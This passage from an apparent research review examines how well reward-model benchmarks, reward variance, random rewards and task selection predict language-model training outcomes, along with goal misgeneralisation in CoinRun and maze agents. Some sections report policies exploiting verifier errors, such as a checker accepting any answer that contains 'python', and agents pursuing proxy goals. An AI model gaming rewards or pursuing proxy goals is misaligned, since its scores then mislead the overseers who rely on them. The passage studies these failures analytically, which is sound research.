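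|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built on a Tulu model, fitted on the training prompts | 9 | 49.8–68.5 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| The same, but fitted on reversed preferences | 3 | 6.1–41.4 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.5–72.6 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| Built on a Tulu model, fitted on other prompts | 2 | 65.8–67.1 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |

The benchmark scores of the nine reward models in the first row span almost 19 points, but the policies trained with them finished within 1.2 points of each other. The best policy came from a reward model that scored only 55.5 on the benchmark.

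Of the 17 reward models, those built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had the highest benchmark scores and did best in best-of-16 sampling. Yet policies trained with them gained at most 2.3 points, compared with about six for the first row, even though Llama 3.1 8B Instruct is not very different from Tulu. Both were trained from the same pretrained model.

Across all 17 reward models, the published figures give a correlation of 0.72 between benchmark score and score after training. The correlation falls to −0.72 when the three models that learned from reversed preferences are excluded. So the benchmark looks like a good guide if the comparison includes those three, which nobody would seriously consider using, and a harmful one if it doesn't.

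Malik and colleagues don't establish why the base model matters so much. The gap remained when they weakened the KL penalty. In a separate test, they found that reward models slightly favour answers from their own base model's family, which may be part of the explanation. The effect of fitting on other prompts is less certain. The two reward models in the last row also did worse at best-of-16 than eight of the nine in the first row, so they may have been less accurate on this kind of task.

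The close results in the first row should also be read with some caution. For each reward model, Malik and colleagues reported the best checkpoint they found across several training settings, which would hide a run in which the policy improved and then collapsed.

### Picking one answer and learning from all of them

An invented example shows how a reward model can be good at selection but bad for training. A policy makes four attempts at a task. The two right answers score 0.9 and 0.1, and the two wrong ones score 0.7 each. Best-of-4 sampling returns the answer with 0.9, which is right. GRPO, the training algorithm that compares attempts at the same task, measures each score against the average of 0.6. It pushes the first right answer up by 0.3, the second down by 0.5, and each wrong answer up by 0.1, so the net push is towards wrong answers.

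Something like this may have happened in *SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025), which introduced reward models that judge software repairs without running tests. Two early versions were almost equally good at picking the best of several attempts, raising the success rate by 4.7 and 4.5 percentage points. Training with the first produced steady improvement, but training with the second became unstable and collapsed.

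The first version was better at telling successes from failures in general, with a 0.095 higher probability of scoring a random success above a random failure. It was also about three times better calibrated. Shum and colleagues recommend measuring both properties as well as selection. With only two reward models, though, the comparison can't show which property made the difference.

Even a good classifier can fail once a policy learns to exploit its errors. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) studied models that check answers to maths problems. Models fine-tuned for this task were much more accurate on a fixed test than general-purpose models, but in a long training run the reward rose sharply without a matching improvement in the policy. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports that training with a 7-billion-parameter reward model made a policy's answers longer, while a 72-billion-parameter one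 kept their length much more stable. Higher scores on the original RewardBench were associated with better reward models overall, but did not reliably lead to better chat performance after training.

### Correlations from six or seven reward models

Other researchers have tried to design benchmarks that predict the results of training better. Personalized RewardBench, by Ma and colleagues, tests whether reward models' scores reflect an individual user's needs. They compared it with two earlier personalisation benchmarks, using six reward models first for best-of-16 sampling and then to train a 0.5-billion-parameter policy. An AI judge scored the answers against each user's needs. The table gives Spearman correlations, which are 1 when two rankings are identical.

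| Benchmark | Correlation with best-of-16 | Correlation with training |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena-Personalized | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| PRISM-Personalized | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| Personalized RewardBench | 0.26 | 0.37 |

Ma and colleagues overstate their result when they conclude that their benchmark is a faithful predictor of training results. If six reward models were ranked at random, a correlation of 0.37 or higher would turn up about a quarter of the time. The paper's confidence intervals for each reward model's accuracy are narrow because they rest on thousands of answer pairs, but the comparison with training still rests on only six reward models. The new benchmark reached 0.93 on a measure that gives most weight to the top of the ranking, largely because the reward model with the highest accuracy also came first in training.

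The reward model with the lowest accuracy ranked only about 54% of pairs correctly, barely better than chance, yet it was the second best of the six for both best-of-16 sampling and training. An engineer using the benchmark to screen out bad reward models would have rejected it.

The best-of-16 ranking predicted the result of training much better than benchmark accuracy did. It matched the ranking after training except that the fourth and fifth places were swapped, which gives a correlation of 0.94. Unlike benchmark accuracy, it depended on answers the policy had written. But it didn't predict how well training would go in absolute terms. Selection with each of the six reward models improved the policy's answers, but training with two of them made the policy worse on average. Training had no KL penalty, which probably made such failures more likely.

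In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) looked for a better predictor of training results in the reasons some reward models write before choosing an answer. They started with two such models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, which scored within a percentage point of each other on three benchmarks. A policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, while one trained with RRM-32B got worse even though its reward kept rising.

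The stated reasons differed considerably in quality. In one illustration, a user says a presentation went terribly, and the reward model correctly prefers the sympathetic reply, but only because it has bullet points. A policy trained with this reward model could learn to add bullet points instead of sympathy. On HelpSteer3, a dataset of human preferences with written comments, 59% of RRM-32B's correct choices came with reasons that didn't match the reference explanation, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B.

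Lai and colleagues therefore counted a choice as correct only if the reasons given for it also matched the reference reasons. Another model, Gemini 3 Pro, wrote the reference reasons, using human comments where available, and judged whether the reasons matched. The researchers then correlated both kinds of score with the average performance of policies trained from the same 8-billion-parameter model.

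| Dataset | Correct choice only | Correct choice and matching reasons |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 0.366 | 0.947 |
| RewardBench 2 | 0.382 | 0.924 |
| PPE-Preference | 0.220 | 0.963 |

These correlations come from seven reward models, and one of them, RRM-32B, accounts for most of the contrast between the ordinary score and the stricter one. Without it, the published figures for HelpSteer3 give correlations of 0.81 for the ordinary score and 0.90 for the stricter one. A benchmark should detect reward models like RRM-32B, and the stricter score did, but one success is weak evidence that it would work on the next such case. The other six models were versions of two Qwen3 models, and Lai and colleagues had trained two of these six to give matching reasons.

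### Matching the prompts

If benchmarks fail because their prompts are unlike the training prompts, testing reward models on the training prompts should help. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, tried this with 13 reward models and four policies of 1 to 3 billion parameters. They trained each policy three times with each reward model, on prompts from the public UltraFeedback dataset. They used another reward model as a stand-in for the true reward.

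Accuracy on RewardBench 2 correlated negatively with the increase in true reward during training. The stand-in for the true reward had also relabelled the benchmark's answers, so a disagreement between the two about which answers were better can't explain this. Accuracy on the UltraFeedback prompts predicted the gains better, but still poorly. No correlation reached 0.4, and some were negative.

This test matched the training prompts but not the policy's outputs, because the answers to be ranked came with the dataset. Shang and colleagues partly corrected for this by using the policy's average score on each prompt. They ignored a ranking error if all the worse answers scored below that average, since such answers generally don't become more common.

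Suppose a reward model gives the policy's own answers an average score of 0.6. If it scores a better answer 0.3 and a worse one 0.4, the adjusted measure does not count the mistake. If it scores them 0.7 and 0.8, the mistake counts, because training would make the worse answer more common. This adjustment usually raised the correlation with training gains, though not above 0.4. The same reward model can have different adjusted scores for different policies, even on identical prompts and answers.

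Shang and colleagues suggest that there may be a limit to how well any measure based on rankings can predict the result of training, since a ranking doesn't record how much better one answer is than another. Razin and colleagues proved that those differences also affect how fast a policy learns.

### What a matched evaluation would contain

The three reward models fitted on reversed preferences scored badly and trained bad policies, and no plausible choice of prompts would have made them useful. A public benchmark is an easy way to filter out reward models with faults that severe, and its results probably carry over from one project to another. But the filter has to be coarse. A cut-off of 60 on RewardBench 2 would have rejected the reward model that trained the best policy and accepted all three that were built on Llama. The reward model that came second for Ma and colleagues had scored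 near chance, which suggests that even a low cut-off can be wrong when the benchmark tests something narrow.

To choose between reward models that pass the filter, an engineer needs an evaluation that resembles the planned training. Its prompts would come from the training set, in the same proportions. The policy would write several answers to each prompt, and people or a trusted check, such as an answer key, would label them. The engineer could then measure how well the scores separate good answers from bad ones, and whether the highest-scoring answers deserve their scores. If the reward model will also choose among drafts for users, the evaluation needs a second set of prompts, taken from deployment.

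Since the policy's answers change during training, the engineer would have to repeat the test on checkpoints from a trial run. That run would use the intended KL penalty and training algorithm, and it would also show whether the reward model works with this policy, which no set of ranked answers has yet predicted reliably. Based on the Llama results, Malik and colleagues similarly advise engineers to copy the top-ranked reward model's recipe and train a new one on their own base model and prompts, rather than download the top-ranked model itself.

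## Why does the same reward help one model and not another?

To predict how fast a policy will learn from a reward model, Razin and colleagues measure how far apart the model's scores are. Their measure is the reward variance, which for a prompt x is

average over answers y from π of [ r(x, y) − r̄(x) ]²,

where r̄(x) is the average score of the policy's answers to x. Suppose a policy gives two answers equally often. If their scores are 0.2 and 0.8, the average is 0.5, each score is 0.3 away from it, and the variance is 0.09. If the scores are 0.50 and 0.51, each is only 0.005 away, and the variance is 0.000025. The reward model's accuracy is the same either way, provided the better answer gets the higher score.

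Reward variance is an average over the policy's own answers, so an answer the policy almost never gives hardly affects it. A reward model therefore has a reward variance only with respect to a particular policy.

### Why a narrow spread slows learning

A language model computes internal numbers called logits and turns them into probabilities. In the simplest case, each answer has its own logit, and training changes that logit in proportion to its effect on the average reward. These effects together make up the gradient. For an answer y, leaving the KL penalty aside, the effect is

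π(y | x) · [ r(x, y) − r̄(x) ].

If two equally likely answers score 0.2 and 0.8, the effect on the better answer is 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15. If they score 0.50 and 0.51, it is 0.0025, which is 60 times smaller. For any number of answers, the sizes of these effects add up to the average distance between a score and the mean score r̄(x), which is at most the square root of the variance. Low variance therefore means a small gradient, even if the reward ranks the answers perfectly.

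When reward variance is low, the gradient starts small, and Razin and colleagues prove that it cannot grow quickly because the higher derivatives are small too. If V is the starting policy's average reward variance over the training prompts, the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to V^(−1/3). Reducing V from 0.09 to 0.000025 makes this minimum time about 15 times longer. The theorem covers ordinary language models and applies to gains in both the true reward and the proxy.

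The other two theorems assume a separate logit for every answer. One shows that a policy can learn arbitrarily slowly from a perfectly accurate reward model but quickly from a very inaccurate one. The inaccurate reward model in the proof scores one good answer far above all the others and can rank the rest almost entirely backwards. The policy soon learns to give the good answer, so the order of the others hardly matters.

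The last theorem shows that different starting policies can need different reward models. Suppose A and B are equally good answers, and a reward model gives 1 to A and 0 to everything else. A policy that already gives A 20% of the time has a reward variance of 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. Another, equally good policy gives B 20% of the time and A one time in a million, so its reward variance is about 0.000001. This second policy would learn much faster from a reward model that gave 1 to B instead.

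Multiplying the scores 0.50 and 0.51 by 60 would restore the gap of 0.6. But engineers estimate the gradient from a limited sample of answers, and the multiplication would also magnify the sampling noise. In preliminary experiments, Razin and colleagues found that rescaling didn't change their results.

### Experiments with reward variance

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, with six reward models. They used another reward model, ArmoRM, as the true reward. Five of the six were trained on different mixtures of Pythia's own answers and answers from the UltraFeedback dataset. The sixth was the true reward with its scores moved closer together but kept in the same order. The table shows four of the six and the true reward.

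| Reward | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted to the policy's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Fitted to an even mixture | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Fitted to UltraFeedback answers | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True reward, squeezed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

Training on the squeezed reward raised the true reward much more slowly than training on less accurate reward models did. For the first couple of epochs (passes through the training prompts), training on one of the proxies raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward itself. Across the six reward models, the gain in true reward after one epoch had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's answers. The negative correlation is largely due to the squeezed reward,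 which Razin and colleagues built to be accurate and slow, so it doesn't mean that accuracy is generally harmful. An average of variance and accuracy correlated most strongly with the gain, at 0.94.

They then tried four public reward models on several starting policies from the Pythia and Llama 3.2 families. The largest reward model had 8 billion parameters and the largest policies had 3 billion. The reward model that produced the highest true reward depended on the starting policy, so no single benchmark ranking could have been right for all of them.

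### Speed and direction

Reward variance affects how fast a policy changes, whether or not the change is an improvement. A reward model that gives 0.8 to a flattering lie and 0.2 to an honest answer has the same variance as one that does the reverse. Of the public reward models, RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every starting policy and produced the largest rise in its own scores. But it was inaccurate, so the true reward didn't rise accordingly. In the Pythia experiment, too, the true reward levelled off sooner, and sometimes fell, when the policy was trained on a proxy instead of the true reward.

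Without a KL penalty, someone who judges rewards alone can fairly say that a slow reward is still a good one, if there is time to train for longer. With the penalty, longer training isn't enough, because narrowing the gap between the scores has the same effect on the best policy as raising β. If β is 0.1 and the reference policy gives both answers equally often, the optimal policy gives the better answer 99.8% of the time when the scores are 0.2 and 0.8, but only 52.5% of the time when they are 0.50 and 0.51.

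The same arithmetic applies to rewards from an answer key. If a policy solves a problem with probability p, its reward variance on that problem is p(1 − p), which is zero when it always fails or always succeeds. One model can therefore learn a lot from a flawless answer key while another learns nothing from it, which is one reason developers choose tasks by difficulty.

### Rewards from a coin toss

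A reward that contains no information should not teach a model anything. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training several open models on maths problems with GRPO, changing only the reward. One reward gave each answer 1 or 0 with equal probability, regardless of what the answer contained.

After 300 steps of this, the MATH-500 score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a maths model from Alibaba, had risen by 21.4 percentage points from 49.4%. MATH-500 is a standard test of 500 problems. Correct rewards raised the score by 29.1 points, and rewarding answers that matched a wrong label raised it by 24.1. Meta's Llama models and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo models gained little or nothing from such spurious rewards, and some got worse.

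By the theory above, the coin toss should have had no consistent effect. Every answer's expected score is 0.5, so the expected scores have zero variance and the average gradient is zero. Most of the rewarded answers may be right, but the answers that lose the toss are right just as often, and GRPO pushes those down. Each update uses a limited number of tosses, so chance will still push the policy in some direction, but it is not obvious why Qwen should drift towards better answers.

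### Clipping and existing habits

Shao and colleagues attribute the gains to clipping, a limit in GRPO on how much one batch of answers can change the policy. The limit applies to each token, which is a word or part of a word. Once a token's probability has risen by more than 20%, high scores stop pushing it up, but low scores still push it down. Once it has fallen by more than 20%, low scores stop pushing it down, but high scores still push it up. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, give the example of a token with a probability of 0.85. It can't rise by 20%, because that would take it to 1.02, but it can fall by more than 20%, and after that it can only be pushed back up. As a result, GRPO tends to make likely tokens more likely even when the scores are random.

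Training with random rewards can help a model if its existing habits are good. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its answers to MATH-500, although it could not run the code. It was right in 60.9% of the answers with code and 28.0% of the others. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers with code to as much as 95.6%. With clipping disabled, random rewards did not reliably improve accuracy, though it rose or fell by chance in individual runs.

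Writing Python helps Qwen2.5-Math-7B but hurts other models. When Shao and colleagues forced every answer to begin with "Let's solve this using Python", Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 15.0 points and Llama3.1-8B-Instruct lost 21.6. A version of OLMo wrote code in 98% of its answers, but was right 21% of the time with code and 40% without. Rewarding it for matching wrong labels made it worse, but it improved by 5.5 points when the reward also required the answer to contain no Python.

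Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, doubt that clipping is the cause. In their runs with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and they calculate that the ordinary part of the update is at least 17 times as large as the part due to clipping. This difference in size doesn't rule clipping out, because the ordinary part averages to zero over many random rewards, while the smaller part due to clipping can add up if it consistently pushes in one direction. Their stronger evidence is that accuracy often improved in training without clipping and sometimes declined with it, which conflicts with what Shao and colleagues found.

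### Problems the model had already seen

Wu and colleagues argue that Qwen had memorised much of the MATH-500 test. They gave models the first 60% of each problem and asked them to continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word for 54.60% of the problems, compared with 3.80% for Llama3.1-8B. It also gave the right answer to 53.6% of these unfinished problems. On a newer test, LiveMathBench, it completed none of the problems and answered 2% correctly.

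The prompt format may be an even simpler explanation for part of the gain. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored much lower when its prompts used the official chat template, the fixed text that marks out a conversation. According to Wu and colleagues, much of the improvement from training only restored the accuracy the model already had without the template.

They then trained the model on newly generated arithmetic problems with five or ten steps, which it could not have memorised. Correct rewards produced steady improvement, random rewards made training unstable with no reliable gain, and inverted rewards quickly ruined performance. This is good evidence that the MATH-500 result doesn't hold for every kind of maths. It doesn't isolate memorisation as the cause, because long sums with decimal answers also differ from competition problems in the skills they need, and perhaps in how much Qwen's habit of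 writing code helps.

Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for signs of recall inside the model. During training on wrong labels, Qwen assigned steadily higher probability to the correct answers to MATH-500 problems, while its predictions of the full text got worse. In Llama and OLMo, both kinds of prediction got worse. Yan and colleagues also identified neurons in Qwen that they could strengthen or weaken to raise or lower its performance on the contaminated tests. However, they counted a problem as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, which would also be true of a problem the model had learned to solve.

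### Model strength

Chen and colleagues propose that random rewards help models that are already right most of the time. Suppose a model makes G attempts at a problem and gets n right. Correct rewards would favor the right answers by a total of n(G − n)/G, the sum of their scores above the group average. Chen and colleagues calculate how much of this total is lost when rewards are random. With 16 attempts, the average loss is 4 when 8 are right and 1.75 when 14 are right, and the loss also varies less in the second case.

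This explains why training is steadier for stronger models, but not why they improve. The average loss is also n(G − n)/G, so random rewards produce no net push towards right answers on average.

Their experiments do show that random rewards can help models other than Qwen. A Llama model that had learned from a stronger reasoning model's answers improved from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps of random rewards, although training later broke down without clipping. The smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B didn't make similar gains. When trained on harder competition problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B stopped improving, while the same Llama model and the 32-billion-parameter QwQ made early gains. But Chen and colleagues say that both the original Llama model and the stronger model that supplied the answers show signs of contamination on MATH-500, so memorisation could still explain the Llama model's improvement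 on that test.

### Identical answers and identical rewards

In all these comparisons, each model trained on its own answers, so the training data differed as well as the models. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) removed that difference in *Probe with Participation Trophies*. They took two checkpoints of the same OLMo model, one from the end of general pretraining and one from slightly later, after it had begun training on a more selective mixture with task-focused data. Each checkpoint answered a set of newly generated arithmetic problems. The researchers assigned random rewards to the answers, then trained both checkpoints on exactly the same answers and rewards. They ran each combination of answers and trained checkpoint 16 times.

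| Source of the answers | Checkpoint trained | Accuracy before | Average gain (points) | Highest final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint | Earlier | 2.5% | +0.6 | 9.5% |
| Earlier checkpoint | Later | 13.5% | +4.5 | 80.0% |
| Later checkpoint | Earlier | 2.5% | +2.9 | 14.0% |
| Later checkpoint | Later | 13.5% | +13.7 | 57.0% |

The later checkpoint gained more regardless of which checkpoint had written the answers. The coin toss rewarded the same number of wrong answers for both, so that number can't explain the difference. Word-for-word recall of a published test can't explain it either, although the later checkpoint may have practised similar problems. The remaining explanation is that the later checkpoint already had some ability that almost any training on the task could bring out.

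In another test, Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a maths problem and show the reasoning. With random rewards, the best of 32 runs raised another OLMo checkpoint's score on real problems from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, no evaluation exceeded 23%. Neither kind of prompt contained a problem to solve, so the model must have improved by using abilities it already had. Mao and colleagues accept that the change could be superficial, such as producing answers more reliably.

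The highest figures exaggerate the effect of random rewards, because picking the best run requires an answer key. The effect also varied as OLMo's training continued. Across twelve later checkpoints, the average change from random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8, and the gain exceeded 10 points at only three.

The effect of correct rewards also depended on the starting model. They raised a very early OLMo checkpoint by 0.4 points on average, and the one from the end of general pretraining by 79.5. Two checkpoints that both started at 3.5% accuracy reached 8.5% and 55% in their best runs. Reward variance may explain part of this difference. A model that always solves the same 3.5% of problems has zero reward variance on every problem, while one that solves each problem 3.5% of the time has a variance of about 0.034.

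### Judging a reward by the model it trains

The gain of 21.4 points is mainly a reason to be cautious about MATH-500 and Qwen, not evidence that rewards assigned by coin toss improve maths ability nearly as much as correct ones. On AIME 2025, a competition whose problems postdate the training data of all the models, Shao and colleagues found a clear advantage for correct rewards, while the other rewards changed Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. A coin toss ranks answers no better than chance on any data, so people can reject it as a measure of quality without training a model.

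The OLMo experiments don't rely on a published test, and they are more relevant to how people judge rewards. If a model improves after training, some of the improvement may be due to the model and the training algorithm. Before crediting the reward, an engineer should train the same model with random rewards as a control, preferably several times because the results vary so much. Shao and colleagues also recommend trying a new reward on several families of models, since many papers had tested theirs mainly on Qwen.

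The starting model also affects how much harm a faulty reward does. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of errors in automatic checks. In one, Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72% on MATH-500 when the rewards for 40% of the questions were reversed, but Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were reversed. Memorisation may have helped Qwen here as well. In another, a checker for arithmetic problems wrongly accepted any answer containing the word "python", and the policy's accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. Yet when Shao and colleagues rewarded Qwen2.5-Math-7B only for writing "python", its maths scores rose. The damage from such an error depends partly on how often the starting policy produces the text that triggers it.

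## Can a correct reward teach the wrong goal when training tasks are narrow or badly ordered?

A checker that accepts any answer containing the word "python" is faulty, and a programmer can find the fault by reading the code. But agents have also learned the wrong goal from rewards that were exactly what their designers wanted. In this alignment failure, called goal misgeneralisation, the agent stays competent in new situations but pursues the wrong goal. Badly chosen tasks can also cause a capability failure, in which the model doesn't learn the task at all.

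### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and must get past monsters and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent for 200 million steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels. Reaching the coin earned 10 points and ended the level, and nothing else earned points. In every training level, the coin lay at the far right, next to a wall.

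They then tested the agent on levels where the coin was placed at random. It still dodged the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. When they made the end wall permeable, the agent went straight through it all 114 times it reached it. The agent's critic, a component that predicts future reward and guides training, predicted the most reward near the wall, and a coin's presence had no discernible effect on its predictions. So although the reward was for coins, the part of the agent that chose actions had learned to move right, and the critic had learned to value getting to the wall.

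The test score alone would have hidden much of this. When Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun*, their agent got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels. A crude program that moved right, sometimes jumping, got the coin by accident 55.50% of the time, so the agent's score is little evidence that it had partly learned the right goal. Armstrong and colleagues think the agent did slightly better only because it had learned to avoid monsters and lava.

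When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in 2% of the training levels, the agent was much more likely to learn to pursue it, and doing so in more levels helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins spread over the last 20% of each level could find coins anywhere. A maze task needed more variation, however. Langosco and colleagues trained a simulated mouse to find cheese in the top right corner, then gradually enlarged the area where the cheese could appear. The mouse kept using location as a guide until the area was quite large.

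### Two goals with the same rewards

In the original training levels, getting the coin and reaching the end were practically the same event. If the engineers had mistakenly written a reward of 10 for reaching the end, the scores and the finished agent would have been the same, as with the buggy and repaired checkers on Python tasks. The scores contained no information about which goal the engineers intended.

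In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) call a training environment ambiguous between two objectives if both have the same optimal policies under every training distribution. They consider training methods that may produce any agent that is fully competent in training. They prove that, in an ambiguous environment, such a method may produce an agent that pursues the unintended objective in new situations and does very badly on the intended one. The RLHF derivation had a similar gap, since it did not determine the policy's behaviour on prompts that never appeared in training.

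The proof shows that this can happen, not that it is likely. Real learning algorithms tend to learn some goals rather than others, even when the rewards fit both equally well. In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow diagonal line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went to the gem 89% of the time. The rewards had not distinguished colour from shape, so the preference for colour must have come from the network and the training algorithm.

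### How many revealing levels are enough?

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studies training that includes levels separating a true goal, such as "get the cheese", from a proxy goal, such as "go to the corner", but only rarely. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true one, as in a maze with cheese in the corner. It is distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the proxy goal falls short of the best possible true return by more than a threshold C, as in most mazes with cheese elsewhere.

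Let α be the share of distinguishing levels in training and β their share in deployment. Returns lie between 0 and 1. A policy that always pursues the proxy goal loses nothing on the non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 on each of the others, so its average loss in training is at most

(1 − α) · 0 + α · 1 = α.

Real training stops short of the optimum, say within ε of it. By the first theorem, if α is no larger than ε, training may stop at a policy that pursues the proxy goal and loses more than βC in deployment. With α at 1%, β at 90% and C at 0.8, the policy would lose at most 0.01 on average in training but more than 0.72 in deployment.

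The second theorem concerns minimax-regret training, in which an adversary chooses the levels where the policy's regret is highest, and the policy learns to minimize that highest regret. Regret on a level is the best possible true return minus the policy's actual return. If the policy ignores cheese outside the corner, the adversary keeps choosing levels where the cheese is outside the corner.

The policy can observe which level it is in, so a single policy could in principle have zero regret on every level. A policy within ε of this ideal has regret of at most ε on every level, so its average loss in deployment is also at most ε for any mix of levels from the set available to the adversary.

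The ε in the second theorem is much harder to achieve, because the theorem assumes that training leaves no level on which the policy fails completely. A policy within 0.01 of the best average can still fail completely on one level in a hundred. The theorem gives a good reason to aim for low regret, but only experiments can show whether existing methods achieve it.

### Random levels against an adversary

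Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this in three kinds of maze, comparing random sampling with two adversarial methods. The replay method samples levels at random, estimates the policy's regret on each and keeps those with the highest regret for further training. The editing method also makes altered copies of the levels it keeps. In the main experiments, these edits could move walls, for example, but couldn't turn a non-distinguishing level into a distinguishing one.

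Both methods require the best possible return on a level. The researchers either calculated it exactly or estimated it from the highest return the agent had achieved there. They varied α from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison.

| Maze | Usual training level | Proxy goal | Random sampling | Adversarial methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Cheese in the top left corner | Go to the corner | Learned the wrong goal until α was about 10% | All generalised correctly at 1%, some at lower shares |
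| Cheese on a dish | Cheese and dish in the same place | Go to the dish | Generalised correctly from about 1% | Generalised correctly at lower shares |
| Keys and chests | 3 keys, 10 chests, reward for opening chests | Collect keys | Learned the wrong goal until α was about 10% | Did better with exact regret, but editing with estimated regret did worse than random sampling |

These results concern alignment because the agents kept their skills. When they performed poorly on the true goal in levels that distinguish it from the proxy goal, they performed well on the proxy goal.

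The failure with keys and chests came from the regret estimates. When there are many keys and few chests, the agent rarely achieves a high return by chance. The highest recorded return is then too low, which makes the estimated regret too low, and the adversary overlooks the levels the agent most needs.

The other main failure came when distinguishing levels were extremely rare, because the replay method can't replay a level it has never sampled. With exact regret, the editing method generalised well in all three mazes at every positive share of distinguishing levels, down to one in 100,000. When the share was zero, it succeeded only if the researchers allowed edits that could create such levels. Even some of the better policies still failed at particular cheese positions.

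Longer training was only a partial substitute for adversarial methods. In the dish maze with α at 0.1%, random sampling gradually stopped producing the wrong goal as training continued past 200 million steps. At lower values of α, even 1.5 billion steps of random sampling didn't achieve what most adversarial methods had achieved in 200 million. The adversarial runs took about twice as long for the same number of training steps, because they also had to try out levels.

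When Abdel Sadek and colleagues had the adversary choose the levels with the lowest return instead of the highest regret, about 80% of the levels it collected in most runs were mazes where the mouse couldn't reach the cheese. Maximising true regret wouldn't favour these mazes, because no policy could do better on them and their regret is therefore zero.

### Goals left over from earlier training

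Training often comes in stages, and an early stage can leave an agent with preferences that a later one doesn't remove. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to reach an object of a certain colour and shape in a maze. Some agents then had a second stage with a different object. The researchers put pairs of objects in new mazes and recorded which object each of 108 agents reached first.

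After the second stage, the agents still favoured features of the first object, even features that the second object lacked. If the two objects shared a feature, such as being red, the agents came to value that feature more and learned less about the second object's distinctive features. In such cases, swapping the two stages could significantly change the agents' final preferences, even though the tasks and their rewards stayed the same.

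This result also concerns alignment, but the effect of order was fairly small overall. Brown and Young's model for predicting the agents' preferences from their training did almost as well when it ignored the order of the stages. They used one type of network, one algorithm and a single run per agent, so the result is weak evidence about how much order matters in a large language model.

### Tasks that are always or never solved

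Developers of language models usually arrange tasks by difficulty to improve capability, not to teach a particular goal. Their main concern is tasks that GRPO can't learn from because the model's attempts are all right or all wrong.

The chance of a mixed result depends on the policy's success rate p. With eight independent attempts, the chance that some are right and some wrong is

1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸.

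This is 99% when the success rate p is 50%, 34% when p is 5% or 95%, and 8% when p is 1% or 99%. *Learning on the Job* (2025) shows that the signal's average strength is also greatest when p is 50%.

Some developers discard tasks on which all attempts earn the same reward, as the DAPO algorithm does. *COPO* (2025) argues that this wastes much of the data for small models, because they fail most tasks on every attempt. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) tracked two versions of GRPO through training and found that the share of problems with no correct attempt correlated at −0.86 with relative performance. This doesn't prove that unsolved problems held the models back, because a model that improves for any reason will leave fewer problems unsolved.

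Pikus, Tiwari and Ye (2025), in *Hard Examples Are All You Need*, varied the training tasks. They sampled several of a model's answers to each of 7,473 school maths problems from the GSM8K dataset, ranked the problems by how often the model got them right, and trained it on a tenth of them. Every run used the same answer key, number of problems and number of updates. The table gives the gain in accuracy on test problems, in percentage points.

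| Problems used | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-14B | Phi-4 | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest tenth | 3.5 | 8.3 | 14.9 | 36.5 |
| Tenth nearest the middle | 26.7 | 24.3 | 28.5 | 39.4 |
| Random tenth | 29.5 | 34.9 | 36.2 | 39.4 |
| Hardest tenth | 34.2 | 39.4 | 37.3 | 40.3 |

For Qwen3-4B, only 3.7% of the training steps on the easiest problems had both right and wrong answers, compared with 34.1% on the hardest. Llama started with much lower accuracy, so even its easiest problems gave mixed results 20.9% of the time, and the choice of problems mattered far less.

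The title overstates the advice, since training on a random tenth of the problems worked nearly as well as training on the hardest tenth for Phi-4 and Llama. Hard problems are also useful only if the model sometimes solves them, and they become more informative as its success rate rises towards a half. Pikus and colleagues report that training on hard problems also helped Qwen3-4B with a harder competition, but its score rose from 33.3% to 40.0% on 15 questions, a gain of one question.

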